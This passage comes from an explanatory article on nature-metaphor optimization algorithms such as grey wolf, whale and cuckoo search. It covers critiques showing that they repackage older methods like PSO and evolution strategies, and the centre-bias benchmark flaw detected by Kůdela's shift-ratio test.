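Campelo and Aranha also looked at the journals where two or more of the methods first appeared. Some specialised in optimization, but journals for applications, particularly in engineering, were much more common. Sörensen had similarly noticed that new metaphors were more frequent in water network design than in vehicle routing, which is closer to the core of optimization research.

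Campelo and Aranha suggest that reviewers in applied fields are less likely to know the older algorithms or the criticism of the new ones, and that some authors choose journals in those fields for that reason. The vocabulary also makes reviewing harder. In one algorithm a bird throws a cuckoo's egg out of its nest, and in another a bee goes scouting. Both mean generating a new random solution when the search has stalled, but a civil engineer could easily take them for separate ideas.

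Their most striking example is a "COVID-19 optimisation algorithm" in a prominent journal of biomedical and health informatics. According to their summary of the abstract, an efficient general-purpose optimizer was necessary because the disease was overloading hospitals and the world had to contain it. The algorithm did not address any medical problem. Where the papers were published has been measured, but the explanation is partly conjecture. Testing it would require data on how often optimization journals had rejected the same manuscripts. Applied journals might also publish more of these algorithms simply because they receive more of them.

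### The up-the-wall game

Sörensen also blames reviewers in optimization for what Burke and colleagues called the "up-the-wall game". The game has no rules, and the only goal is to get higher up the wall than one's opponents, which here means reporting better benchmark results. A paper that analyzes why a method works may teach readers more, but Sörensen writes that such papers tend to get a short review asking for results that match the best known. Authors therefore focus on scores. Some tune their settings separately for each test problem, and some even tune the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices.

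This account is based on experience of peer review, and the published record only partly supports it. When Ma and colleagues compared 11 new algorithms, most of them from 2019 and 2020, with strong methods from 2017, ten of the 11 did worse. The methods that beat them included variants of evolution strategies and of differential evolution, a 1995 method that moves one solution by the difference between two others. If papers had to beat the best existing method to be published, those ten should have been rejected. But Ma and colleagues report that inventors generally compare their algorithms with basic versions of older ones on classical test functions. Authors who can choose which algorithms to compare against can nearly always report an improvement. Campelo and Aranha have seen papers that compared a mammal-based algorithm only with other mammal-based algorithms.

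Inventors sometimes published an algorithm without any test score. The MDE Lab (2019), a research group at the University of the Aegean, sorted nature-inspired algorithms by how their first papers had tested them, with a separate table for those whose inventors had not applied them to any problem.

Once an algorithm has a name, other researchers can publish papers that apply it to a new problem, adjust one of its formulas and call the result "improved", or combine it with another algorithm. A set of 500 algorithms makes 124,750 possible pairs, and each pair can be tried on many problems. Sörensen says these follow-up papers almost always report strikingly good results. *Recent Advances in Grey Wolf Optimizer, its Versions and Applications* reviews the many follow-up papers on the grey wolf optimizer, and has 155 citations in Scopus. The Bestiary counts only the paper that introduced each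 method, so its totals exclude all of this later work.

### How weak methods spread without anyone intending it

Standards may fall without the deliberate calculation by authors that some of these explanations suggest. Smaldino and McElreath built a computer model of science in which standards fall even though nobody cheats or responds to incentives.

The model has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which represents how careful its methods are. Careful work takes time, so the probability that a laboratory starts a study in a given time step is

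h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

A laboratory also has a power, W, which is the probability that it detects a true hypothesis. Its false-positive rate, the probability that it finds support for a false one, is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

Laboratories can publish new positive results but not new negative ones. The expected number of papers per time step is therefore h × (0.1 × W + 0.9 × α). With W fixed at 0.8, as in one set of simulations, the formulas give these values:

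| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting level) | 0.625 | 0.05 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 0.20 | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 (minimum) | 1 | 0.67 | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory in the table publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, eight per 100 steps compared with five, but readers cannot tell them from the 60 false ones.

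After each step of the simulation, one laboratory closes and a new one replaces it. The program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again, and the one with the most credit for publications founds the new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. The real-life equivalent would be a productive professor whose students set up their own groups. Over a million time steps, the laboratories' effort fell and the share of false findings rose, because careless laboratories had more credit and so founded more successors.

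Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat earlier studies. If a result failed to replicate, the laboratory that published it lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. This happened because some careless laboratories always escaped the penalty, and those had the most successors.

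Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt Smaldino and McElreath's model from its written description. They reproduced every result except one, and traced the exception to a coding error that had kept replication from affecting a laboratory's success. In the corrected version, replication first rises to nearly 100% of studies, because careless replications are easy to publish, and is later replaced by careless new research. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed the error in a correction to their original article and kept their conclusions.

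Campelo and Aranha cite the original model as part of their explanation for the large number of metaphor-named algorithms. In optimization, effort would mean tuning the competing algorithms properly, comparing against the strongest ones, and testing on unfamiliar problems. An author who skips these steps finishes sooner and is more likely to report a win, and students may learn that comparing against default settings is normal. The model shows that such a process could produce poor comparisons without bad faith, but to establish that this happened in metaheuristics, one would have to trace how testing habits passed between research groups.

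Copying colleagues who appear successful can also do harm. In the simulations described in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), the more strongly researchers adopted this strategy, the less successful their theories actually were. This was partly because signs of success were unreliable, but even reliable signs would have drawn too many researchers to the same few approaches. Metaheuristics has hundreds of named approaches, but they are less varied than they appear if a large share are variants of the same classical methods, as Molina and colleagues found.

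### The case for more algorithms

Defenders of new algorithms point to the limits of old ones. In *A Review on Influx of Bio-Inspired Algorithms*, Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) criticize many of the new algorithms but give the usual reasons for inventing them. Genetic algorithms and particle swarms often settle too early on a poor solution and need careful tuning. Researchers designed the grey wolf and whale algorithms, among others, to reduce these problems.

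The weaknesses are real, but researchers had also been correcting them within the older families, so Ma and colleagues' comparison with the improved versions of 2017 is a better test than a comparison with the originals. One newcomer, an algorithm inspired by butterflies, was competitive with those improved versions. It also used covariance matrix adaptation, a technique from evolution strategies that adjusts the size and direction of its random steps during the run.

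The 2025 survey of pioneering algorithms claims more broadly that the steady arrival of new algorithms "underscores a persistent need" to meet new challenges in optimization. But the supply of algorithms doesn't prove there is demand for them, since authors would also keep producing them if journals rewarded novelty and no user needed another one. *Mitigating Metaphors* (2019), a guide that redescribes many of these methods in ordinary terms, found that the premise for a new algorithm was often just the wish to capture some behaviour.

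Many authors also appeal to a theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems in 1997 for problems with a finite number of possible solutions. Let a₁ and a₂ be any two search algorithms that never evaluate the same solution twice, and let d be a list of the objective values that a search might find in its first m evaluations. Then

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

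where P is the probability of finding exactly that list and each sum runs over every possible objective function f. In other words, if every objective function counts equally, all search algorithms perform equally well on average.

A small case shows why. Suppose a driver can choose among three routes, A, B and C, each either good or bad, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible objective functions. The driver has time to try two routes. Trying A and then B fails only if both are bad, which is true of two of the eight functions. Trying C and then A also fails in two. No rule can do better. Whichever route the driver tries first is bad in four of the functions, and in those four, each remaining route is good in exactly two, so the first result doesn't help the driver choose the second route.

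Authors have often presented this result as a reason for their work. The antlion paper of 2015 states that the theorem "allows researchers to propose new algorithms", and the grey wolf paper credits the theorem with keeping the field highly active. A 2021 paper used it to introduce an algorithm based on the tale of Ali Baba and the forty thieves. The theorem does rule out a single best algorithm for all conceivable problems, which leaves room for new ones, but it applies to the new ones too. Averaged over all functions, an algorithm based on Ali Baba does no better than random search, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an advantage on the problems people care about.

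Its main assumption is also unrealistic, because in practice similar solutions usually have similar values. If routes A and B share most of their roads, they might always be both good or both bad, which leaves four possible functions. Trying A and then B now fails in two of the four, while trying A and then C fails in only one. Knowing something about the roads therefore leads to a better rule. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues add that later work has shown that the theorems do not hold for continuous problems, which the wolf, antlion and Ali Baba algorithms were intended to solve.

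The theorem is also hard to reconcile with these papers' results. The Ali Baba paper, for example, promises "superior scores" on current and new real-life problems. An author who relied on the theorem would have to say which problems the algorithm suits, what those problems have in common, and which others it should do worse on.

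## Taking the wolf, whale and cuckoo algorithms apart (2014 to 2026)

An author may be able to show that a new algorithm contains a new idea without being able to say which problems it suits. Camacho Villalon, Stützle and Dorigo, three critics at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, have looked for new ideas in the most cited metaphor-based algorithms. They started in 2018 with one inspired by water drops. In a 2020 paper, they concluded that the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms repeat ideas from PSO, and in two longer papers in 2022 they analysed the components of seven algorithms.

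Their method, component-based analysis, has four steps:

1. Remove the metaphor. A wolf, a moth or an egg becomes a candidate solution, and the alpha wolf becomes the best solution.
2. Write the update rule, the formula that turns one solution into the next, in standard notation.
3. Match each part of the rule to a part of an earlier method.
4. Return to the metaphor and ask whether it supplied anything useful for optimization, and whether that was new when the algorithm appeared.

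Camacho-Villalón and colleagues leave the metaphor until last so that readers can judge the formulas without it.

### The grey wolf optimizer

In the metaphor, alpha, beta and delta wolves lead a hunt and the rest of the pack follows. In plain terms, the three best solutions of the current round steer all the others. For each solution x, the program computes three points, one for each leader y₁, y₂ and y₃:

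sₖ = yₖ − φ · (2rₖ − 1) ⊙ |2qₖ ⊙ yₖ − x|

The new position is their average, or centroid:

x(t+1) = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

Here rₖ and qₖ are vectors of fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, the bars mean the absolute value of each coordinate, and φ falls steadily from 2 to 0 during the run.

Suppose the task is to minimize (x − 3)². The three best solutions are 4, 5 and 7, another solution is at 10, and the run is half over, so φ = 1. With typical random numbers, the solution at 10 moves as follows.

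| Leader y | q | Distance between 2qy and 10 | r | 2r − 1 | Point s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.8 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7 − 0.2 × 3 = 6.4 |

The average is 4.6, which has a value of 2.56 and would now be the second-best solution. As φ approaches 0, the three points converge on the leaders, and every solution moves to the leaders' average.

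The critics match this rule to a 2011 version of PSO. In that version, each particle also has three points: its current position x, a point P = x + φ₁·a ⊙ (p − x) in the direction of its own best position p, and a point L = x + φ₂·b ⊙ (l − x) in the direction of its neighbourhood's best position l. The program computes their centroid c, draws a random point x′ from the ball centred at c with x on its surface, and sets the new velocity to ω·v + x′ − x.

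In the earlier PSO example, the particle was at 10 with velocity 2. Its own best position was 8 and its neighbourhood's best was 4. With the same random numbers, P is 8.8, L is 4.6 and the centroid is 7.8. The random point then lies between 5.6 and 10. If it is 7, the velocity becomes 0.7 × 2 + 7 − 10 = −1.6, and the particle moves to 8.4.

Both algorithms therefore average three points that depend on good solutions. However, every grey wolf solution follows the same three leaders, while each particle uses its own information. The grey wolf program also keeps no velocity and no memory of a solution's own best position, and it moves each solution straight to the centroid instead of drawing a point around it. Its random number q multiplies a leader's position, not the difference between two positions, so the step size depends on where the origin is. This dependence later proved to be a serious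 flaw.

According to Camacho-Villalón and colleagues, the factor φ(2r − 1) was added to repair the algorithm. The inventors had written that an earlier form was "prone to stagnation in local solutions". Camacho-Villalón and colleagues take that form to be the same formula without the factor, and conclude that the hunting behaviour itself produced a poor optimizer.

This reconstruction is doubtful. Without the factor, each point equals a leader minus a distance, so the average of the points can never exceed the average of the leaders. In the example, the points would be −2, 1 and 4, and the new solution would be their average, 1. If the best possible solution were at 20 and the leaders were at 14, 15 and 17, no new solution could exceed 15.3. Such a program could only drift toward lower numbers, so the inventors probably never relied on it.

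The critics have better evidence against the metaphor. The inventors list seven steps in a wolf hunt, but the algorithm models only encircling and attacking. The inventors also added a search for other prey, which the algorithm needs but which is not among the seven steps. They say that beta and delta wolves join a hunt only occasionally, but in the algorithm these wolves help lead every hunt.

### The whale optimization algorithm

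Mirjalili, who co-wrote the grey wolf and whale papers, published the moth-flame algorithm between them, in 2015. At each step, the whale program uses one of three rules:

- the grey wolf formula for a single leader, with a randomly chosen solution as that leader;
- the same formula with the best solution as the leader;
- the moth-flame formula, x(t+1) = y + e^δ · cos(2πδ) · |y − x|, where y is the best solution and δ is a random number.

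The program uses a random leader for about a quarter of its moves at the start of the run and for none in the second half.

The moth-flame formula is supposed to represent the spiral of bubbles that humpback whales blow around their prey. With y = 4 and x = 10, δ = −1 gives 4 + 0.37 × 6 = 6.2, and δ = 0.5 gives 4 − 1.65 × 6 = −5.9. The same factor multiplies every coordinate, so all the points a solution can reach this way lie on a straight line through the best solution, not on a spiral.

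The whale paper acknowledges a connection with the grey wolf algorithm and gives the main differences as the spiral and the choice between a random leader and the best one. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues object that it does not mention Mirjalili's use of the same spiral equation in his moth algorithm a year earlier. That leaves the random leader as the only addition to Mirjalili's previous algorithms. The critics compare it to velocity in PSO, which also keeps solutions from all gathering in one place.

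### Cuckoo search

Xin-She Yang and Suash Deb presented cuckoo search in 2009, and by January 2022 their two main papers on it had almost 8,700 citations. Cuckoos lay eggs in other birds' nests, and a host that notices a foreign egg may throw it out or abandon the nest. In *An analysis of why cuckoo search does not bring any novel ideas* (2022), Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle found that the metaphor, the published outline and the released code do not match.

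In the outline, the program changes one randomly chosen solution, lets the result replace another randomly chosen solution if it is better, and then abandons a fraction of the worst ones. The code does something else in each round:

1. It adds a random step to every solution. The steps come from a Lévy distribution, which gives mostly small steps and a few very long ones.
2. It compares each changed solution with its original and keeps the better of the two.
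3. For each coordinate, with a set probability, it adds a random fraction of the difference between two randomly chosen solutions.

Neither version follows from the metaphor, because cuckoos have no way of selecting the best eggs. The discrepancy also means that two researchers who both report results for "cuckoo search" may have run different algorithms.

The critics identify the first two steps of cuckoo search as the mutation and survival selection of the (μ+λ) evolution strategy, which dates from 1981. Evolution strategies had used the Lévy distribution since 2002. The third step comes from differential evolution. The critics conclude that cuckoo search "is the same as" the 1981 strategy with the third step added.

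Cuckoo search matches the older methods less closely than that. Suppose a parent with value 1 has an offspring with value 2, a parent with value 10 has an offspring with value 9, and lower is better. A (μ+λ) strategy keeps the best two of the four, 1 and 2. Cuckoo search compares each offspring only with its own parent, so it keeps 1 and 9. Differential evolution adds the difference between two solutions to a third chosen at random, while cuckoo search adds it to the solution being changed. The order of the steps also matters. In the critics' account of the code, the result of the third step goes into the next round even if it is worse, so cuckoo search, unlike a (μ+λ) strategy, can lose its best solution.

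Still, the critics have shown that cuckoo search is built from known parts. Even its pairwise comparison is standard in differential evolution. But the critics have not shown that cuckoo search as a whole is an existing algorithm.

### Four more algorithms

The critics reached similar conclusions about the algorithms below. The last column lists differences that remain after the match.

| Algorithm | What the program does | Closest earlier method, according to the critics | What still differs |
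|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent water drops (2007) | Builds solutions link by link, using a shared table of "soil" | Ant colony optimization | Nothing essential: the critics call it a special case |
| Firefly (2009) | Moves each solution toward every better one in turn, with a pull that weakens over distance, and adds a random step | Parts of three PSO variants from 2004 to 2008 | The strength of the pull depends on distance, not on the gap in objective value |
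| Bat (2010) | Moves a solution toward the best one, or tries a random point near the best one | PSO without the pull toward a particle's own best, plus the acceptance rule of simulated annealing | The rule can refuse an improvement, while annealing accepts some worsening |
| Antlion (2015) | Averages a perturbed good solution with the perturbed best one, then keeps the best of old and new | The (μ+λ) evolution strategy | Mutation comes before recombination and uses a rescaled random walk |

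Such an analysis can also improve a program. The antlion algorithm, for example, simulates a long random walk for every coordinate of every solution it changes. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues point out that the end point of a long walk follows a nearly normal distribution, so drawing a single normal random number gives almost the same result with far less computation.

### How different an algorithm must be to count as new

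Critics of metaphor-based algorithms often write that one algorithm "is" another, but this can mean at least three things:

- **An exact special case.** Under some settings, the older method becomes the new one, as an evolution strategy becomes harmony search. Anything the new algorithm achieves, the older method can achieve too.
- **A variant.** The two share a main structure, but no settings of the older method reproduce the new one. Either could be better, and only experiments can show which.
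- **A combination of known parts.** Each part has a precedent, perhaps in several different methods. The combination may still be new, and it may or may not be useful.

The critics have shifted between these meanings. In the cuckoo paper, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues wrote that their earlier work had shown that the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms are special cases of PSO. Their detailed analysis later in 2022 has headings such as "The grey wolf optimizer is PSO", but the text under them mostly describes variants. By 2026, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues called the grey wolf's behaviour "remarkably similar" to PSO, the claim that the formulas support.

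Some of the matches hold only if small differences are ignored. The critics derive the moth-flame formula from a 2007 PSO variant by fixing two of its coefficients. With those settings, the variant multiplies the distance to the best solution by e raised to a nonnegative power, which is at least 1, whereas the moth-flame factor can be zero or negative. The critics do list this difference when they discuss the same formula in the whale algorithm. They also acknowledge knowing of no PSO variant that pairs solutions by rank exactly as the moth-flame algorithm does.

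A more general worry is that PSO has so many variants that a determined critic could find a precedent for almost anything. Reconstructing firefly takes parts from three of them. Geem's complaint that Weyland had "tweaked" one algorithm into another was weak for harmony search but is stronger here.

However, the PSO variants differ from one another about as much as the grey wolf algorithm differs from them, and their inventors published them as versions of PSO. Readers therefore knew which method to compare them with and which part had changed. An inventor who thinks three shared leaders work better than individual memories can publish that as a change to PSO. *Grasshopper Optimization Algorithm (GOA)* (2024) asks whether a new source of inspiration justifies a new name when the algorithm closely mirrors or simplifies a well-known one.

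Researchers have not agreed on how different an algorithm must be to count as new. The critics ask for a new idea that is useful in optimization, but comparing formulas can show only whether the idea is new. To test whether it is useful, researchers can run an ablation, in which they replace the new part with its older counterpart and measure what changes. For the grey wolf algorithm, they would give each solution its own leaders and change nothing else. The critics' 2022 analyses compare formulas, so they are much stronger evidence that the algorithms lack new ideas than that the algorithms perform poorly.

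### What inventors and other researchers have said

Dan Simon introduced biogeography-based optimization in 2008, with a metaphor of species migrating between islands. Poor solutions tend to copy values from good ones. In 2011, Simon and three co-authors compared it with genetic algorithms and described it as a generalization of a genetic algorithm with global uniform recombination, in which each value in a new solution can come from any member of the population. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues cite this as a case where even a well-motivated metaphor led back to an old method.

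But a generalization, unlike a special case, includes the old algorithm and adds something to it, here the migration rates that depend on quality. Simon's result doesn't show whether the addition helps. Researchers can test that by using the old algorithm as the baseline.

Yang (2010) made a similar claim when introducing the bat algorithm in *A New Metaheuristic Bat-Inspired Algorithm*, writing that PSO and harmony search are both special cases of it and suggesting that it was potentially more powerful than either. *Bat Algorithm* (2012) repeated the claim. Yang and the critics agree that the bat algorithm and PSO are closely related, but disagree about which is a special case of the other.

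The critics are right about the velocity formula. The bat formula has PSO's pull toward the swarm's best position but lacks its other pull, so no setting of it can produce both. PSO's formula, however, becomes the bat formula when its inertia weight is set to 1 and that other pull is removed. The claim about harmony search also fails, because the bat algorithm never builds a solution from the values of several stored ones.

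Yang also reported large gains. On one test function with 16 variables, the bat algorithm needed 7,923 evaluations on average and PSO needed 32,756. The extra sampling near the best solution might explain the difference, and a comparison with PSO using the same sampling would have tested this.

Other researchers have defended the grey wolf algorithm. In *Social Interactions Matter*, Lira, Macedo and colleagues (2024) recorded which solutions influenced which others during a run and represented these interactions as a network that changes over time. They also built a version of PSO in which particles follow a few leaders, as in the grey wolf algorithm. The two algorithms' networks could still develop differently, and the researchers concluded that the grey wolf algorithm is "probably not just a variation of PSO".

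This is evidence that the two algorithms don't match exactly, which is already clear from their formulas. It is weaker evidence that the grey wolf algorithm contains a new idea, because two accepted versions of PSO might also produce different networks. One would need to know whether the grey wolf algorithm differs from PSO more than those versions differ from each other.

### Measuring equivalence by experiment

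In *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026) made a broader attempt to measure such differences. They do not defend the flood of new algorithms, but they consider it uncritical to claim that two algorithms are the same without comparing how they behave.

Their program describes each run with a list of numbers. After every generation it records four properties of the population: its diversity, the mean and standard deviation of its objective values, and how closely those values correlate with distance from the best possible solution. For each individual, it records the distance travelled, how winding the path was, and the mean and spread of its objective values. A run with 500 generations and 20 individuals gives 4 × (500 + 20) = 2,080 numbers.

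One algorithm serves as the reference. An automatic tuner then runs a second algorithm 10,000 times from the same starting population, trying different settings to make the second algorithm's list as similar as possible to the reference list. The measure is cosine similarity, the sum of the products of matching numbers divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. Fister and colleagues count two algorithms as equivalent if their similarity is above 0.99. They repeated each comparison from 151 starting populations.

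They tested PSO, firefly, bat, simplified "accelerated" versions of PSO and firefly, and a firefly algorithm they had modified to keep good solutions. The only test problem was to maximize −(x₁² + … + x₁₀²), whose best value is 0.

| Reference | Imitator | Mean similarity | Imitator's mean final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated PSO | Accelerated firefly | 1.000 | −0.06 |
| PSO | Accelerated PSO | 0.986 | −0.27 |
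| PSO | Bat | 0.957 | −224 |
| PSO | Modified firefly | 0.708 | −0.0009 |
| PSO | Firefly | 0.183 | −6,420 |
| Bat | Modified firefly | 0.941 | −0.08 |
| Bat | Accelerated PSO | 0.907 | −0.14 |
| Bat | PSO | 0.727 | −8.1 |

Only the accelerated versions of PSO and firefly passed. Simple algebra also shows that they use the same formula, despite their different metaphors. One program computes (1 − β)x + βg and the other x + β(g − x), where g is the best solution, and both add the same kind of random step. With x = 10, g = 4 and β = 0.2, both expressions equal 8.8.

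The other scores are harder to interpret. PSO and its accelerated version fail the test when compared with each other, so failing the test does not mean that two algorithms belong to different families. Bat scores 0.957 when it imitates PSO, but PSO scores only 0.727 when it imitates bat, so the score measures how well one algorithm can copy another, not whether they are equivalent.

Cosine similarity can also rank imitators oddly. PSO, the reference, reached almost exactly 0. The modified firefly algorithm did nearly as well but scored 0.708 for similarity, while the bat algorithm ended at −224 and scored 0.957. Part of the reason may be that cosine similarity ignores overall scale.

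The original firefly algorithm may have performed poorly because of its settings. The pull between fireflies shrinks with distance r as e^(−γr²), and the tuner could not set γ below 0.1. At a distance of 10, the pull is at most about 0.00005 of its full strength, so distant fireflies barely attract one another.

Yang's printed formula for the bat algorithm adds a multiple of x − g, the bat's position minus the best solution, to the velocity. This pushes the bat away from the best solution whenever the frequency is positive. Fister and colleagues print the formula the same way, but Camacho-Villalón and colleagues analyse it with the opposite sign. The two groups' different verdicts may therefore apply to different algorithms.

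The framework also has a stricter category, strong equivalence, which requires every number in the two lists to match. Even harmony search and its matching evolution strategy would probably fail this test, because they make their random decisions in a different order and so would follow different paths from the same starting population.

Fister and colleagues reject the general claim that the bat algorithm is PSO. But they write that the two can behave equivalently if one switches off the bat algorithm's local sampling and acceptance rule and allows PSO a wider range for one coefficient. This fits the component-based analysis, in which the bat algorithm is a simplified PSO with two additions.

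They also agree with the critics about metaphors. They tested whether metaphors had inspired several components of these algorithms, and rejected the idea after comparing the update rules. All five rules start from a solution and add one or two terms, and four of the five pull toward the best solution found so far.

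## Test problems that rewarded searching the middle (2012 to 2023)

Comparing formulas can show that the grey wolf optimizer contained few new ideas, but not why its published results were good. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *The defect of the Grey Wolf optimization algorithm and its verification method*, found a reason for some of them. The algorithm performs well when the best solution is 0, and worse the farther the best solution is from 0. Many standard test functions have their best solution at exactly 0, which is also the middle of the search region. These functions therefore make it easy to mistake *centre bias*, a tendency to search near the middle whatever the problem, for an effective search method.

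The simplest of them is the sphere function, x₁² + … + x₃₀², with every variable between −100 and 100. *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) lists 13 widely used functions of this kind. Eight have their best point at exactly 0 in every coordinate, so a program that evaluated only the centre would solve all eight. Four more have their best point near the centre. For Rosenbrock's function, for example, it is at 1 in every coordinate, in a region from −30 to 30. The last has its best point far from the centre, at about 421 in every coordinate, in a region from −500 to 500.

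### Why the grey wolf optimizer does well at zero

The cause is the distance term in the grey wolf formula, |2qy − x|, where y is a leader, x is the solution being moved and q is random. The program subtracts a random multiple of this distance from y. As a simple example, suppose all three leaders are already at the best point, and in every round q is 0.8 and the multiple is 0.2.

If the best point is 0 and x is 1, the distance is |0 − 1| = 1 and the solution moves to 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2. If the best point is 20 and x is 21, the solution is just as close to its goal, but the distance is now |32 − 21| = 11 and the solution moves to 20 − 0.2 × 11 = 17.8. The next rounds continue in the same way:

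| Round | Distance from the best point when it is at 0 | Distance from the best point when it is at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 2.97 |

When the leaders are at 0, the distance term shrinks as the solution approaches them, so the steps get smaller. When the leaders are at 20, the term stays large even as the solution approaches. In a real run the random numbers vary, and the steps eventually shrink because the program lowers the multiplying factor over time, not because the search is getting closer.

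*The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (Xu, Zhong and Yu, 2026) takes a general check for this flaw from earlier work. When a rule builds a new solution by adding multiples of existing ones, moving the whole problem leaves the rule's behaviour unchanged only if the multiples add up to 1. A particle that moves 60% of the way from x toward a good position p goes to 0.4x + 0.6p, which passes. The grey wolf step above is 0.2x + 0.68y, which fails because the multiples add up to 0.88. If the leader and the solution were both at 20, the program would still move the solution to 17.6.

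The whale algorithm reuses the grey wolf formula, so it has the same flaw. The moth-flame formula uses the distance |y − x|, which doesn't change when the test problem is shifted. The whale algorithm failed Kůdela's later tests, while the moth-flame algorithm passed.

The salp swarm algorithm depends on the location of the search region in another way. Its leading solution starts from the best one found so far and adds or subtracts

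c × (u × (upper bound − lower bound) + lower bound)

where u is random and c falls from 2 toward 0 during the run. With bounds of −100 and 100, this term averages zero. With bounds of 1,000 and 1,001, c is about 0.037 halfway through the run, so the term is about 37 in a region only 1 wide, and the program has to put the solution back on the edge. Castelli and colleagues found that moving a two-variable sphere function away from the origin was enough to make the algorithm do worse than random search.

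### The shift-ratio test

A reader does not need to find the faulty term to detect the bias. Kůdela's test moves each function's best point a little and measures how much worse the program then does:

1. Run the program 20 times on each of the 13 functions, with 30 variables and at most 50,000 evaluations per run. Record the average error, which is the best value found minus the best possible value. Count any error below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸.
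2. Replace each function f(x) with f(x + s), where s is 10% of the range in every coordinate, and repeat the runs. For the sphere function s is 20, so the best point moves from 0 to −20.
3. For each function, divide the shifted error by the unshifted error.
4. Take the geometric mean of the 13 ratios, which means multiplying them together and taking the 13th root. A result above 10 counts as centre bias.

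The shifted problem is about as hard as the original, so an unbiased program should have a ratio near 1. Rastrigin's function shows how large the difference can be. It is the sum of x² − 10 cos(2πx) + 10 over all 30 variables, each between −5.12 and 5.12, and it has a valley near every whole number. Kůdela reports these average errors:

| Algorithm | Unshifted | Shifted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
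| Differential evolution | 398 | 398 | 1.00 |
| L-SHADE, an improved differential evolution | 10.8 | 11.0 | 1.02 |
| Runge Kutta optimizer (2021) | 10⁻⁸ | 29.9 | 3 × 10⁹ |

The shift moves the best point by 1.024 in each coordinate, almost exactly the width of one valley. A solution at the bottom of the neighbouring valley has an error of about 0.995 per variable, or 29.85 for all 30. Judging by its error on the shifted problem, the Runge Kutta optimizer probably stayed in the valley nearest the centre in nearly every coordinate, although other combinations of valleys could give the same total.

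It still had a far smaller error than differential evolution on the shifted function, which is possible because the ratio measures how much a program's performance changes rather than how good it is. Differential evolution's error of 398 is very poor. By a rough calculation, about two in a thousand random points have a lower error, so the best of 50,000 random points would have beaten it. Xu and colleagues confirmed that random search passes the test.

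The geometric mean keeps one extreme ratio from deciding whether an algorithm passes. An algorithm named after the satin bowerbird had a ratio of almost 50,000 on one function and between about 1 and 6 on the others. The ordinary average of its ratios is about 3,800, but the geometric mean is 3.95, so it passes. Even a ratio as large as the Runge Kutta optimizer's on Rastrigin's function would give a geometric mean of only 5.4 if the other twelve ratios were all 1, though two such ratios would raise it to 29.

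### Half of the algorithms failed

Kůdela applied the test to 90 methods published between 1987 and 2022 and flagged 47. Sorting the published results by date shows how recent the problem is:

| Year of publication | Methods tested | Methods flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | 23 | 0 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 28 | 13 |
| 2019 to 2022 | 39 | 34 |

The earliest flagged methods in Kůdela's sample of 90 were teaching-learning-based optimization (2012), wind driven optimization (2013) and the grey wolf optimizer (2014). They may not be the earliest overall, because the sample was not random. Its programs came from one software library and a code-sharing site. In *Evaluating center-seeking and initialization bias* (2014), Davarynejad, van den Berg and Rezaei had already measured considerable bias in the gravitational search algorithm, which was not in the sample.

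Researchers had known about the danger even longer. The paper index Sciweavers lists Monson and Seppi's *Exposing origin-seeking bias in PSO* under 2005. *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (2014) describes an earlier study that found the bias in an unusual variant of PSO and suggested that all population-based methods might share it. Kůdela's results contradict that suggestion, since standard PSO had a ratio of 0.97, but variants can differ from the standard form. In *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research* (2020), LaTorre, Molina and colleagues write that many versions of genetic algorithms, PSO and differential evolution have exploited best points at the center, and name shifting those points as a popular remedy.

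Giving up metaphors did not prevent the bias. The abstract of the Runge Kutta paper criticizes "cliché" methods that imitate animals and are tested on easy problems, and presents the paper's own method as "metaphor-free". That method's overall ratio was about 74,000. The arithmetic optimization algorithm, which was also presented as mathematically based, had the highest ratio of all 90, about 10 billion. Castelli and colleagues cite an analysis that found the same fault in two winners of a 2016 optimization competition. Each contained a procedure that drew its solutions toward the origin.

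The results do not show that the inventors of biased methods knew about the flaw, although Kůdela writes that the methods "utilize this flaw to appear competitive". An inventor who tries several formulas on centred functions and keeps the one with the best scores will tend to select a biased formula without noticing. Most inventors of flagged methods had only one or two. According to Kůdela, the exception is the group of Mirjalili, Gandomi and Heidari, which was responsible for 20 of the 47 flagged methods. Shared formulas and testing habits might explain why the group had so many.

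### How biased algorithms perform on fairer problems

A high ratio shows that an algorithm's results on centred functions are misleading, but the algorithm could still be useful on other problems. Kůdela had tested this in *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022). The paper compared seven recent centre-biased methods with two of the oldest methods in the field, on shifted functions and on more advanced test problems. One of the seven was consistently better than the two older methods, and three were about as good. Two did very badly, and the last was barely better than random search.

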